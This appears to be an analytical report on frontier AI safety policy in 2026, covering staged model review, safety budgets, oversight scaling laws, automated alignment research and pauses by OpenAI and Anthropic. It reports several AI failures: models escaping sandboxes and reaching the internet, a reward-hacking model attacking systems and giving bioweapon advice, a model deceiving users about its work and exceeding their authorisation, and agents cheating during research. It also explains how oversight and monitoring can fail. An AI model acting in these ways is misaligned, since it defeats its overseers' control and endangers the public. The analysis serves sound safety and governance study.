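The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the approach to the whole life of a model, which it divides into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model must pass a safety review before moving to the next.

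During research, OpenAI assumes it can't yet trust the model's alignment and relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Models train in sandboxes with limited privileges, inside virtual machines that separate them from the underlying computers, on a cluster with no connection to the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously attack this system, trying to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

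Internal deployment removes much of that containment. Employees may give a model access to the internet and the company's code, infrastructure and Slack messages, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The model could then leak data or send sensitive information to the wrong place, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, limits built into the surrounding systems and live monitoring. Reviewers therefore face a harder question before this stage than before training, because a sandbox can contain a badly aligned model for a while, but an assistant with access to the company's code has to behave well most of the time without one.

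Release exposes the model to many more people, some of whom will try to misuse it, so it should have the strictest safeguards against misuse. Internal use should have the strictest requirements for alignment, because employees may let the model work on the code and infrastructure that the company uses to build its next model, whereas each customer normally gives it access only to their own systems.

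Under OpenAI's review process, the company's determinations "may" go to its Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but OpenAI does not commit in the post to having every move between stages reviewed this way. It would make sense to require this review at least for the move into internal use, because outsiders can examine a model once it is public but often don't know that it exists at the internal stage.

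## Should spending on safety grow with capability, and by how much?

Monitors, secure clusters and safety cases all take staff time and compute that a developer could otherwise use to improve its models. There is a good case for spending more on them as models become more capable, but a much weaker one for any particular share of the budget, because nobody has shown how much protection a given amount of spending provides.

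### The argument for matching growth

The argument that safety work should keep up with capability has three premises:

1. A more capable model can do more harm when it fails or when someone misuses it.
2. Safety work takes time, so a developer can't produce it on the day it becomes necessary.
3. If capability grows faster than protection, the gap between what models can do and what developers can prevent gets wider.

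Dario Amodei's forecast after the Hugging Face attack in July illustrates the first premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents more capable than those in the attack, but no more misaligned, could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, but the premise holds as long as more capable agents can do more damage at the same level of misalignment.

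Anthropic's experience in early 2026 supports the other two. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring the company was producing reinforcement learning environments (the tasks on which it trains its models) faster than its review systems could vet them. When it overhauled those systems, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as rewards that a model could win by cheating.

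To find out what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building bioweapons. None of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. Training only on flawed tasks exaggerates the effect of a run in which one task in ten is flawed, and Anthropic was testing its own explanation of its own incidents. Still, this is a fairly direct example of safety work falling behind and of the harm that could follow.

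The premises don't establish that spending more will close the gap. Some safety problems may need ideas that more money won't produce any sooner, and a developer can also narrow the gap by delaying capability work.

### Three meanings of "track"

Someone who says that safety spending should track capability may mean that safety should get a fixed share of the budget, that safety spending should grow as fast as the models' abilities, or that a developer should spend whatever it takes to have safeguards ready for the next capability threshold. These rules can lead to very different budgets.

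Suppose a developer has 100 units to spend and gives 20 to safety. Capability work then grows fivefold each year while safety work doubles.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability work, growing fivefold a year | 80 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Safety work, doubling each year | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Safety's share of the total | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| Safety work needed to keep a 20% share | 20 | 100 | 500 |
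| Safety work needed to grow eightfold a year | 20 | 160 | 1,280 |

The last row applies if safety has to grow as fast as METR's time horizons and these double every four months. Safety's share would then have to rise to 29% after one year and 39% after two. A different measure of capability would give a different budget. A model's exam score can't rise eightfold if it already gets half the answers right, so "growing at the same rate" means little without a specified measure.

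An AI developer's spending on compute can realistically grow fivefold in a year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and internal use rose from at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. Those totals include safety research, so they don't show whether safety's share rose or fell.

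A falling share isn't necessarily dangerous. The developer in the example does four times as much safety work after two years, which might be plenty if the main tasks are writing better tests and fixing flawed training environments, but would be far too little if each new model needed a new method of oversight. The threshold approach accounts for this by starting from the work that needs doing, but it is harder to state as a rule and much harder for an outsider to check.

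### The one-third proposal and OpenAI's 20% pledge

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known proposal for spending a fixed share on safety. It calls on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. This includes research on making models honest, robust and easier to interpret, as well as tests for dangerous abilities. The paper presents one third as comparable to spending on capabilities. The figure is a judgement about priorities rather than an estimate of what adequate safety would cost.

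OpenAI had made a narrower promise in July 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date to this work over four years. The pledge didn't cover securing model weights or preventing ordinary misuse, and because it counted only compute already secured, its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If a company has 100 units of compute when it makes such a pledge and 1,000 a few years later, the promised 20 units fall from 20% of its compute to 2%.

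OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. OpenAI had not published a schedule for delivering the compute or a method of counting it, so nobody outside the company could check its progress while the team existed.

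### How much developers spend now

Bengio and colleagues estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, and the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University put the share at about 2% for 2017 to 2022. Publications are a weak guide to effort inside companies, which keep much of their safety and capabilities work private. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis* (2025) counted roughly 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety worldwide and 500 on policy and other non-technical work. There is no comparable count of people working on capabilities, so these figures don't show safety's share of staff.

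The most useful figure for compute comes from Anthropic, which devoted about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research by AI agents, the share was 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives the dates as 13 to 20 July and lists alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of what the company counted as safety.

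Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, so it calls its figures conservative. If 6% of compute went clearly to safety and another 10% served both purposes, for example, a different rule could have raised the reported share to as much as 16%. Safety research also tends to need less compute than training large models, so safety's share of staff could be much higher than 6%. However, the figures cover only one week, which may not be typical, and Anthropic classified the work itself.

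| Figure | Share of what | What counts as safety |
|---|---|---|
| At least one third (proposal, 2024) | AI research budgets of major companies and public funders | Safety research and ethical use |
| 20% (OpenAI's pledge, 2023) | Compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | Research on aligning superintelligent AI |
| 1–3% (estimate, 2024) | AI publications | Papers on AI safety |
| 6% (Soni) | Anthropic's AI research compute in one week | Alignment, interpretability, evaluations and similar work, leaving out anything that served capability equally |
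| 12% (Soni) | The part of that work carried out by AI agents | The same |

According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic's draft prospectus for investors didn't disclose how much the company spends on safety research and described the returns on that spending as unclear. Anthropic also acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers. Under two shaky assumptions, that the July week was typical and that "AI research" covers the same computers as the estimate by Tom's Hardware, 6% would be about $360 million over six months.

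A prospectus also has to appeal to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz says he thinks the company used the document to play down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. If he is right, Anthropic could be spending more on safety than it wants to advertise, but it may find that spending harder to defend now that it has public shareholders.

Regular disclosure would help. Anthropic plans to keep publishing the measurements reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and says it would expect them to change if developers coordinated to slow down.

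Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose logging every workload and classifying it as capability work or not. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. That leaves at most 29% for safety and everything else, so a company could cut capability research sharply without moving all the freed compute to safety. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could limit errors to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, the error could be as large as the entire safety share Anthropic disclosed.

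### The staff transfers of 2026

Anthropic has also announced two temporary moves of staff into safety and security. In August it disclosed that it had moved about 150 product engineers since April. Fortune described their new work as security, while Anthropic lists security, reliability and privacy. In the other move, some researchers left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. The company explained the decision by saying that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, which is close to the third premise.

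Amodei announced the second move on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had already reassigned dozens of technical employees and was moving "over 100 more", as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the first group came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and that the second includes some of the company's senior technical leaders. They are joining projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

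The November transfers should shift the balance between capabilities and safety staff more than hiring the same number of new safety staff would. Suppose a company has 800 people working on capabilities and 200 on safety. Hiring 100 more safety staff raises safety's share from 20% to 27%, while transferring 100 people raises it to 30% and also reduces the capability teams by an eighth. We would need the sizes of Anthropic's teams to calculate the actual change. Transferred staff also take time to become useful in a different field, although a reinforcement learning engineer probably already knows a good deal about how models learn to cheat.

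### Why spending is a poor measure of protection

One objection to a spending target is that it measures effort rather than results. For example, Anthropic redirected 150 engineers and paused most new product features for its spring security campaign, but by its own account the work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. Claude models reached real computer systems from one of those evaluation environments because somebody had left internet access open. Checking the configuration would have cost very little, and no spending target, however large, would have required it.

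The cost of some kinds of safety work also grows faster than that of others. OpenAI's monitoring of its agents becomes more expensive with every task they do, and interpretability research costs more for larger models. But the fine-tuning that reduced sycophancy in Google's models took little compute, and a well-designed sandbox can be used for many training runs. A fixed percentage will therefore be too much for some of this work and too little for the rest.

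A developer that has to meet a target may also relabel existing work as safety work, such as the training that makes a chatbot pleasant to use or the security that protects its trade secrets from competitors. Requiring results makes this harder. Amodei's proposed legislation would block models above certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him. That rule doesn't depend on how much the developer spent, but it does require a way to measure improvements in safety, which has turned out to be difficult.

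### Safety benchmarks that rise with capability

Many tests that researchers describe as safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their overall capability. They used the following method:

1. Collect the scores of many models on standard capability benchmarks, and put the benchmarks on a common scale.
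2. Find the weighted sum of these scores along which the models differ most. Statisticians call this the first principal component, and here it accounted for about three quarters of the variation. Each model's value is its capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability score and again by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. With n models and no ties, it is

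ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Take five models in order of capability. If their safety ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.9, so the safety test contains little information that the capability score doesn't. If the safety ranks are 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, the sum is 14 and ρ is 0.3, so the test is mostly measuring something else.

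Scores on several well-known benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. Resistance to jailbreaks was much less closely related to capability. On WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models tended to look more dangerous. Two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy correlated very differently with capability, because one of them also improves when the model gets more answers right.

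A company could train a larger model and cite its better TruthfulQA score as progress on safety without having done any safety work. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing and recommend that safety research concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically with capability.

A safety property that correlates highly with capability still matters, since people are better off with a truthful model whatever made it truthful, but it may not need its own budget. The correlation may not last, because trends can reverse in larger models. Still, the study weakens the simple form of the proportional argument, which treats all safety problems as growing with capability. Some problems shrink as models improve, so a developer should spend its safety money on those that don't.

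### What happens as the overseer falls behind

Oversight is one problem that could get harder, because people and weaker models will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, using four games in which one language model tries to catch or defeat another. In one, the overseer looks for a backdoor hidden in code, and in another, a judge hears a debate in which one side argues for a false answer. The other two are Mafia, a party game about spotting liars, and a wargame simulation.

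They rated each model with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. If the overseer's score is O and the other system's is S, the overseer's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

Players with equal scores each win half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of games, and one 400 points behind wins 9%. The researchers gave models separate scores for overseeing and for evading oversight in each game, and compared these with the models' general ability. Scores typically stayed flat while models were too weak to play the game properly, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models had mastered the game. In some games general ability helped one side more than the other, so an overseer 400 points behind in general ability didn't always have a 9% chance of winning.

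Engels and colleagues then modelled nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. At a general gap of 400 points, the best arrangement succeeded 51.7% of the time in the debate game, but only 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% with backdoored code and 9.4% in the wargame.

Adding intermediate models does not always improve oversight, because every check in the chain has to succeed. If neither side has an advantage, two checks across gaps of 200 points both succeed only about 6% of the time (0.24²), compared with 9% for a single check across the full 400 points. If the task favours the overseer by 300 points, the two checks both succeed 41% of the time, compared with 36% for the single check. Research that makes the overseer's job easier could therefore be more useful than adding overseers.

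These games are much simpler than supervising a real agent. A developer can also limit a model's access, combine several monitors and recheck suspicious work, so the percentages aren't forecasts of how often companies will lose control. The more useful result is that success depends on the gap between overseer and system. The odds stay the same if both improve by 400 points, but they get worse if the next model pulls further ahead of anything the developer trusts to check its work, even if the developer doubles its safety budget.

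This supports the second meaning of "track", but for overseers' ability rather than for money. Using better AI models as monitors may be a fairly cheap way for oversight to keep up, but only if the developer has good reason to trust them.

### Can AI models do the safety research?

If AI can speed up safety research as much as it speeds up capability research, safety might keep pace without a larger share of the staff. Anthropic tested part of this idea in August 2026. Claude worked one at a time on ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model and measured the result, then tried again. A monitoring agent read each proposal before training began and rejected any that just trained the small model to copy Claude.

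The study scored methods by how much of the "safety gap" they closed, meaning the gap between a model's score on a set of benchmarks and a perfect score. For example, raising a score from 60 to 90 out of 100 closes 75% of the gap. Claude closed between 26% and 96%, depending on the failure, without reducing the general abilities measured. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

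On deception, Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed an average of 20%. The comparison favors Claude, which made more than 150 attempts in one run, whereas the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their methods after seeing the results. The best human proposal was also much closer to Claude's best than the two averages were to each other. Anthropic treats the comparison mainly as evidence that Claude can find promising methods for people to refine.

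The second experiment is more relevant to larger models. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The method used just over 2,000 training examples, and Anthropic describes it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in an earlier project, in April 2026, nine agents recovered 97% of the performance gap on a safety research task for about $18,000 of compute, while two people working for a week recovered 23%.

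This suggests that spending could soon be an even worse measure of safety work. But an agent can only improve a model's score on a benchmark that already exists, and the failures developers fear most may be too rare or too new to have one. Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where many of its recent problems began. The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts the company checked. It caught them largely because Opus 4.8's bad intentions still tend to appear in its written reasoning, which may not be true of later models.

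OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring. But he thinks AI could also produce many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that safety progress is unlikely to be fast enough for developers to make full use of that acceleration. OpenAI published this as his expectation, without a model or data on how quickly safety research improves.

The two views are compatible. An agent that can fix ten known alignment failures can probably also improve ten capability benchmarks, so it matters whether automation helps one kind of research more than the other. Pretraining research has an advantage because its main measure, loss, is precise and easy to compute. Safety researchers often disagree about what to measure, and a model may score well for the wrong reasons.

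Compute could widen the difference. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Tadepalli uses the formula to argue that AI labour accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, after allowing for the extra compute. Nobody has established that the formula also applies to safety research, but it can serve as an illustration. If AI multiplied the available labour by ten in both safety and capability research, and safety's compute stayed the same, safety progress would speed up about 3.5 times. If capability research also got five times the compute, its progress would speed up about 7.3 times. Safety research would then accelerate about half as much as capability research, despite equal automation.

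That is a reason to watch safety's share of compute more closely as AI does more of the research. The 12% figure from July is mildly encouraging because it means Anthropic's AI agents used a larger share of their compute for safety than the company's research as a whole did. But 12% is still a small share if automated safety research turns out to be limited by compute.

### When safety research speeds up capability

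Some safety research makes models more useful, which can bring forward the risks it was meant to reduce. The usual example is RLHF, which researchers developed partly to make AI follow human wishes. OpenAI then used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success drew far more money into building larger models. Supporters of RLHF can reply that a model that ignores instructions isn't safe either, and that companies would have found another way to make chatbots helpful, though nobody can test that second claim.

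Anthropic's latest tools raise the same concern. Anthropic has published the software from its automated alignment study so that others can align their own models, but much the same cycle of proposing, training and testing would also work to improve scores on a coding benchmark.

Developers need not avoid safety research that also makes models more capable, but they should account for the overlap when dividing the money. Protecting weights, monitoring agents and testing for dangerous abilities do relatively little to make the next model more capable, while research on following instructions or on better training tasks does more. A fixed-share rule could push companies towards the second group, because that work both satisfies the rule and improves the product. Counting dual-purpose work as capability work, as Anthropic did in July, reduces that incentive.

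### Setting the amount

A developer can work backwards from the next capability threshold by listing the safeguards a model at that level would need, estimating how long each will take to build and test, and starting early enough to finish. If capability doubles every four months and a safeguard takes a year to build, work has to start when models are at one eighth of the threshold. If the doubling time falls to two months, work has to start at one sixty-fourth. Faster progress therefore requires spending on safeguards to begin at a lower level of capability, whatever share of the total budget goes to safety.

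This method covers only dangers that somebody has anticipated. A minimum share is a useful supplement because it pays for researchers to look for new problems and protects their work when a product deadline approaches. The evidence doesn't favour a minimum of a third over a fifth, and 6% of compute in one week isn't enough to show that Anthropic spends too little. Its backlog of unvetted training environments is better evidence, because it shows a specific job the company was not doing fast enough.

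Developers could publish measures alongside their spending, such as the share of training environments they reviewed before use, the share of planted flaws their auditors found, or how long they took to stop an escaped agent. If these get worse from one model to the next, the safety budget is too small or is spent on the wrong things. More money will help only if the missing work can be finished before the next model arrives. Anthropic found that improving monitoring and reducing cheating get harder as models advance, so developers may increasingly be unable to finish that work in time.

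## When should a developer slow down or stop scaling?

A developer whose safety work isn't ready for the next model can delay the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026, on terms they set themselves. Both also complain that holding back puts them at a disadvantage to competitors, so much of the dispute over pausing is about whether rivals would stop too.

### Four positions on pausing

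OpenAI's leaders argued for continuing in May 2023. They expected powerful AI to make the world much better, and they doubted that anyone could stop it. Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* quotes their reasoning that AI gets cheaper to build every year and more groups are building it. They said stopping them all would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

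Amodei has defended continuing to scale, at least for that period, arguing that developers need capable models to learn how to make them safe. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Pausing to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This approach depends on developers finding mistakes in time and on the mistakes being small enough to correct afterwards. OpenAI had never released the model at the centre of the Hugging Face attack, so customer feedback could not have exposed the problem first.

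Others think developers should pause only when a model reaches a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop this idea in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, describes its aims in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because a missing safeguard would delay their next model. He also hoped that broad agreement on conditional pauses would lead to regulation.

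Amodei now wants to slow frontier AI development as a whole, but not to stop it. In his November essay, he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent the time on alignment. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) similarly raised the possibility of a collective limit on how much frontier capability could grow each year.

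The remaining group wants development to stop. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, made a narrower demand in September, when he asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until it has guardrails approved by a third party, Mowshowitz reports. Unlike a permanent ban, Uthmeier's demand would let OpenAI eventually resume development by showing that its safeguards work.

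### Critics who think the slowdown goes too far

Amodei acknowledges that his warnings have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. A company that calls its technology dangerous is also advertising how powerful it is. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the training delay, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News. But they had been trading for less than two weeks, and one day's price is poor evidence of motive. A company can also profit from a warning that is true, so we can't judge the size of the risk from the charge of hype.

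Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a warning about regulatory capture from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil. He argues that rules written for companies with "armies of lawyers" would let today's leaders write the rules and keep everyone else out. This is a real danger for a startup hoping to build frontier models, but less so for the many companies that only use such models, since Amodei's proposed rules would apply to developers at or near the frontier. Some of those rules would also hurt the leaders most. If a company had to wait before using its best model for research, competitors would have time to catch up.

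Le Pogam's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down. For example, a government could block a model because its developer had criticised the president, and call the decision a safety measure. Amodei wants regulators to follow clear procedures, which would help if courts could enforce them quickly. Without that protection, officials could use a power meant for dangerous models to stop harmless ones.

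### The cost of pausing alone

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to pause until their safeguards are ready. The scores in this table are illustrative. They combine a developer's commercial position with its exposure to harm from unsafe AI, and higher scores are better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A scores 3, B scores 3 | A scores 0, B scores 4 |
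| A continues | A scores 4, B scores 0 | A scores 1, B scores 1 |

Developer A does better by continuing to scale, whatever developer B does. If B pauses, A gains customers and a technical lead by continuing. If B continues, A would lose its position by pausing, and the danger from B's model would remain. B faces the same choice, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both continue and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had paused.

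Verification helps because it lets each developer make its own pause conditional on the other's. Suppose the scores are monthly and each developer promises to pause for a year as long as the other does. If both keep the promise, each scores 36 over the year. A developer that secretly continues scores 4 a month until the other finds out and resumes work, and 1 a month after that. If discovery takes a month, the cheater scores 15. Cheating from the start scores higher than keeping the promise only if it stays hidden for more than eight months.

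A fixed end date weakens a mutual pause between two developers. A developer that cheats in the last month gains an advantage and leaves the other no time to respond, and each may expect the other to cheat. Ending the pause when both have met a safety standard gives them less opportunity to plan around the end date.

The developers may also be more cautious than the table assumes. Suppose continuing alone scores 2 instead of 4, because a lead is worth less to a company that fears what its own model might do. Each developer then prefers to pause if the other does. A should pause if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same, so reliable evidence of B's restraint could be enough to make A pause without threats. OpenAI describes roughly this position in *People must remain in control of the future*, which says the company increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether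 other developers follow comparable standards.

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not whether it is training one or using it internally, so companies could coordinate releases with little monitoring. When OpenAI shelved a model in September, Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its largest new models until about the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone caught up. He advised against announcing this because of legal concerns. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. A joint pause in training would need some kind of inspection, such as by the evaluators Amodei wants to embed in each company. He expects some forms of coordination to require government support for legal reasons.

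Real developers also have more than one rival. Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of its lead. If all the US companies delayed by six weeks together, they would keep their relative positions and lose between about an eighth and a quarter of their lead over China. A joint delay can therefore last longer than a solo one before using up the same share of the lead, but it can't last indefinitely unless China joins.

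### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that language. The company's explanation matches the cell of the table in which A pauses and B continues. Anthropic warns in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that in this situation "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, similarly told Time magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

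The table supports part of this argument. A developer that pauses alone does worse than one that continues, so a promise to pause regardless of what others do is hard to keep. But Anthropic also claims that a solo pause could make the world less safe, which the table doesn't show. That depends on whether Anthropic's research and example reduce risk more than its competing increases it. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If Anthropic stopped, its rivals might feel less pressure to hurry, or they might take its customers and carry on as before. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be larger.

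The old promise also had exceptions, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to make a case to the US government for regulation.

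The biggest change was in where Anthropic starts. Under the old policy, it began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. It now begins with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them only if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. This matters because if two competing developers each wait for strong evidence of the other's restraint before showing any, neither goes first. A company that pauses while it still has doubts about its rival gives that rival a reason to believe a joint pause is possible.

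Version 3.4, which replaced version 3.3 on 8 July 2026, sets out two situations in which Anthropic still commits to delay:

- It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to developing one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it at least matches their protection.

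A model is "highly capable" if it meets the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which means either that it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or that automation dramatically accelerates AI progress. Neither commitment applies to a less capable model, however dangerous, or to a close race in which rivals are careless or their safeguards are unknown. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it alone would decide whether to do so.

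Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They thought the promise to pause had made releasing an unsafe model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that an actual pause would have shown governments the danger was serious. They worried that a report admitting high risk while defending a release would attract less attention. They came to see the new version more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The old rules had also discouraged the company from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. Williams and Freund concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a promise nobody would keep, but feared other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

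Some people had relied on the promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another says people made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replies that his own writing on such commitments had generally discussed escape clauses, and that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. He adds that political support for slowing AI fell well short of what he had hoped. One critic answers that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. That objection applies to every voluntary framework, including Anthropic's current one.

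### What OpenAI paused in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI paused frontier reinforcement learning and a major training run, The Free Press Journal and Help Net Security reported. At the time, the company was tightening security around GPT-6 Astra because of the model's possible cyber abilities.

In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the pause to an internal model that had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI says the pause had "a real competitive cost", but didn't disclose its length in its November post. The company also moved engineers onto security. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

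The week after announcing the September pause, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the paused models. Mowshowitz quotes The Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

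OpenAI gave up the release but kept the pretrained base model, which it hoped to put through further reinforcement learning. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. This is evidence that alignment tests can stop a launch. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if customers loved a model that its safety staff thought was dangerous, because here OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons not to release.

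### What Anthropic delayed

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the new model's alignment and better protect its weights, and it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Small-scale research continues during the delay, according to the Japanese news site Mynavi News.

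Mathur reports that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company is also assessing how significant new algorithms affect safety and monitorability before it uses them in training. If a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning silently, for instance, the company could find out before spending months training on it.

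Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at flagging misuse. Because the pause applies to general releases, selected customers may still get limited access. The pause came weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* dates to earlier in November. Anthropic had separately delayed the internal deployment of a frontier model, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that holding back models internally and commercially had caused "costly delays".

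Anthropic's third measure is an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research, once it has established that internal use is safe.

| When | Developer | What it held back | Limits or exceptions | Stated reason |
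|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Frontier reinforcement learning, including a major run | Work on Astra could continue under stricter controls | Astra's possible cyber abilities |
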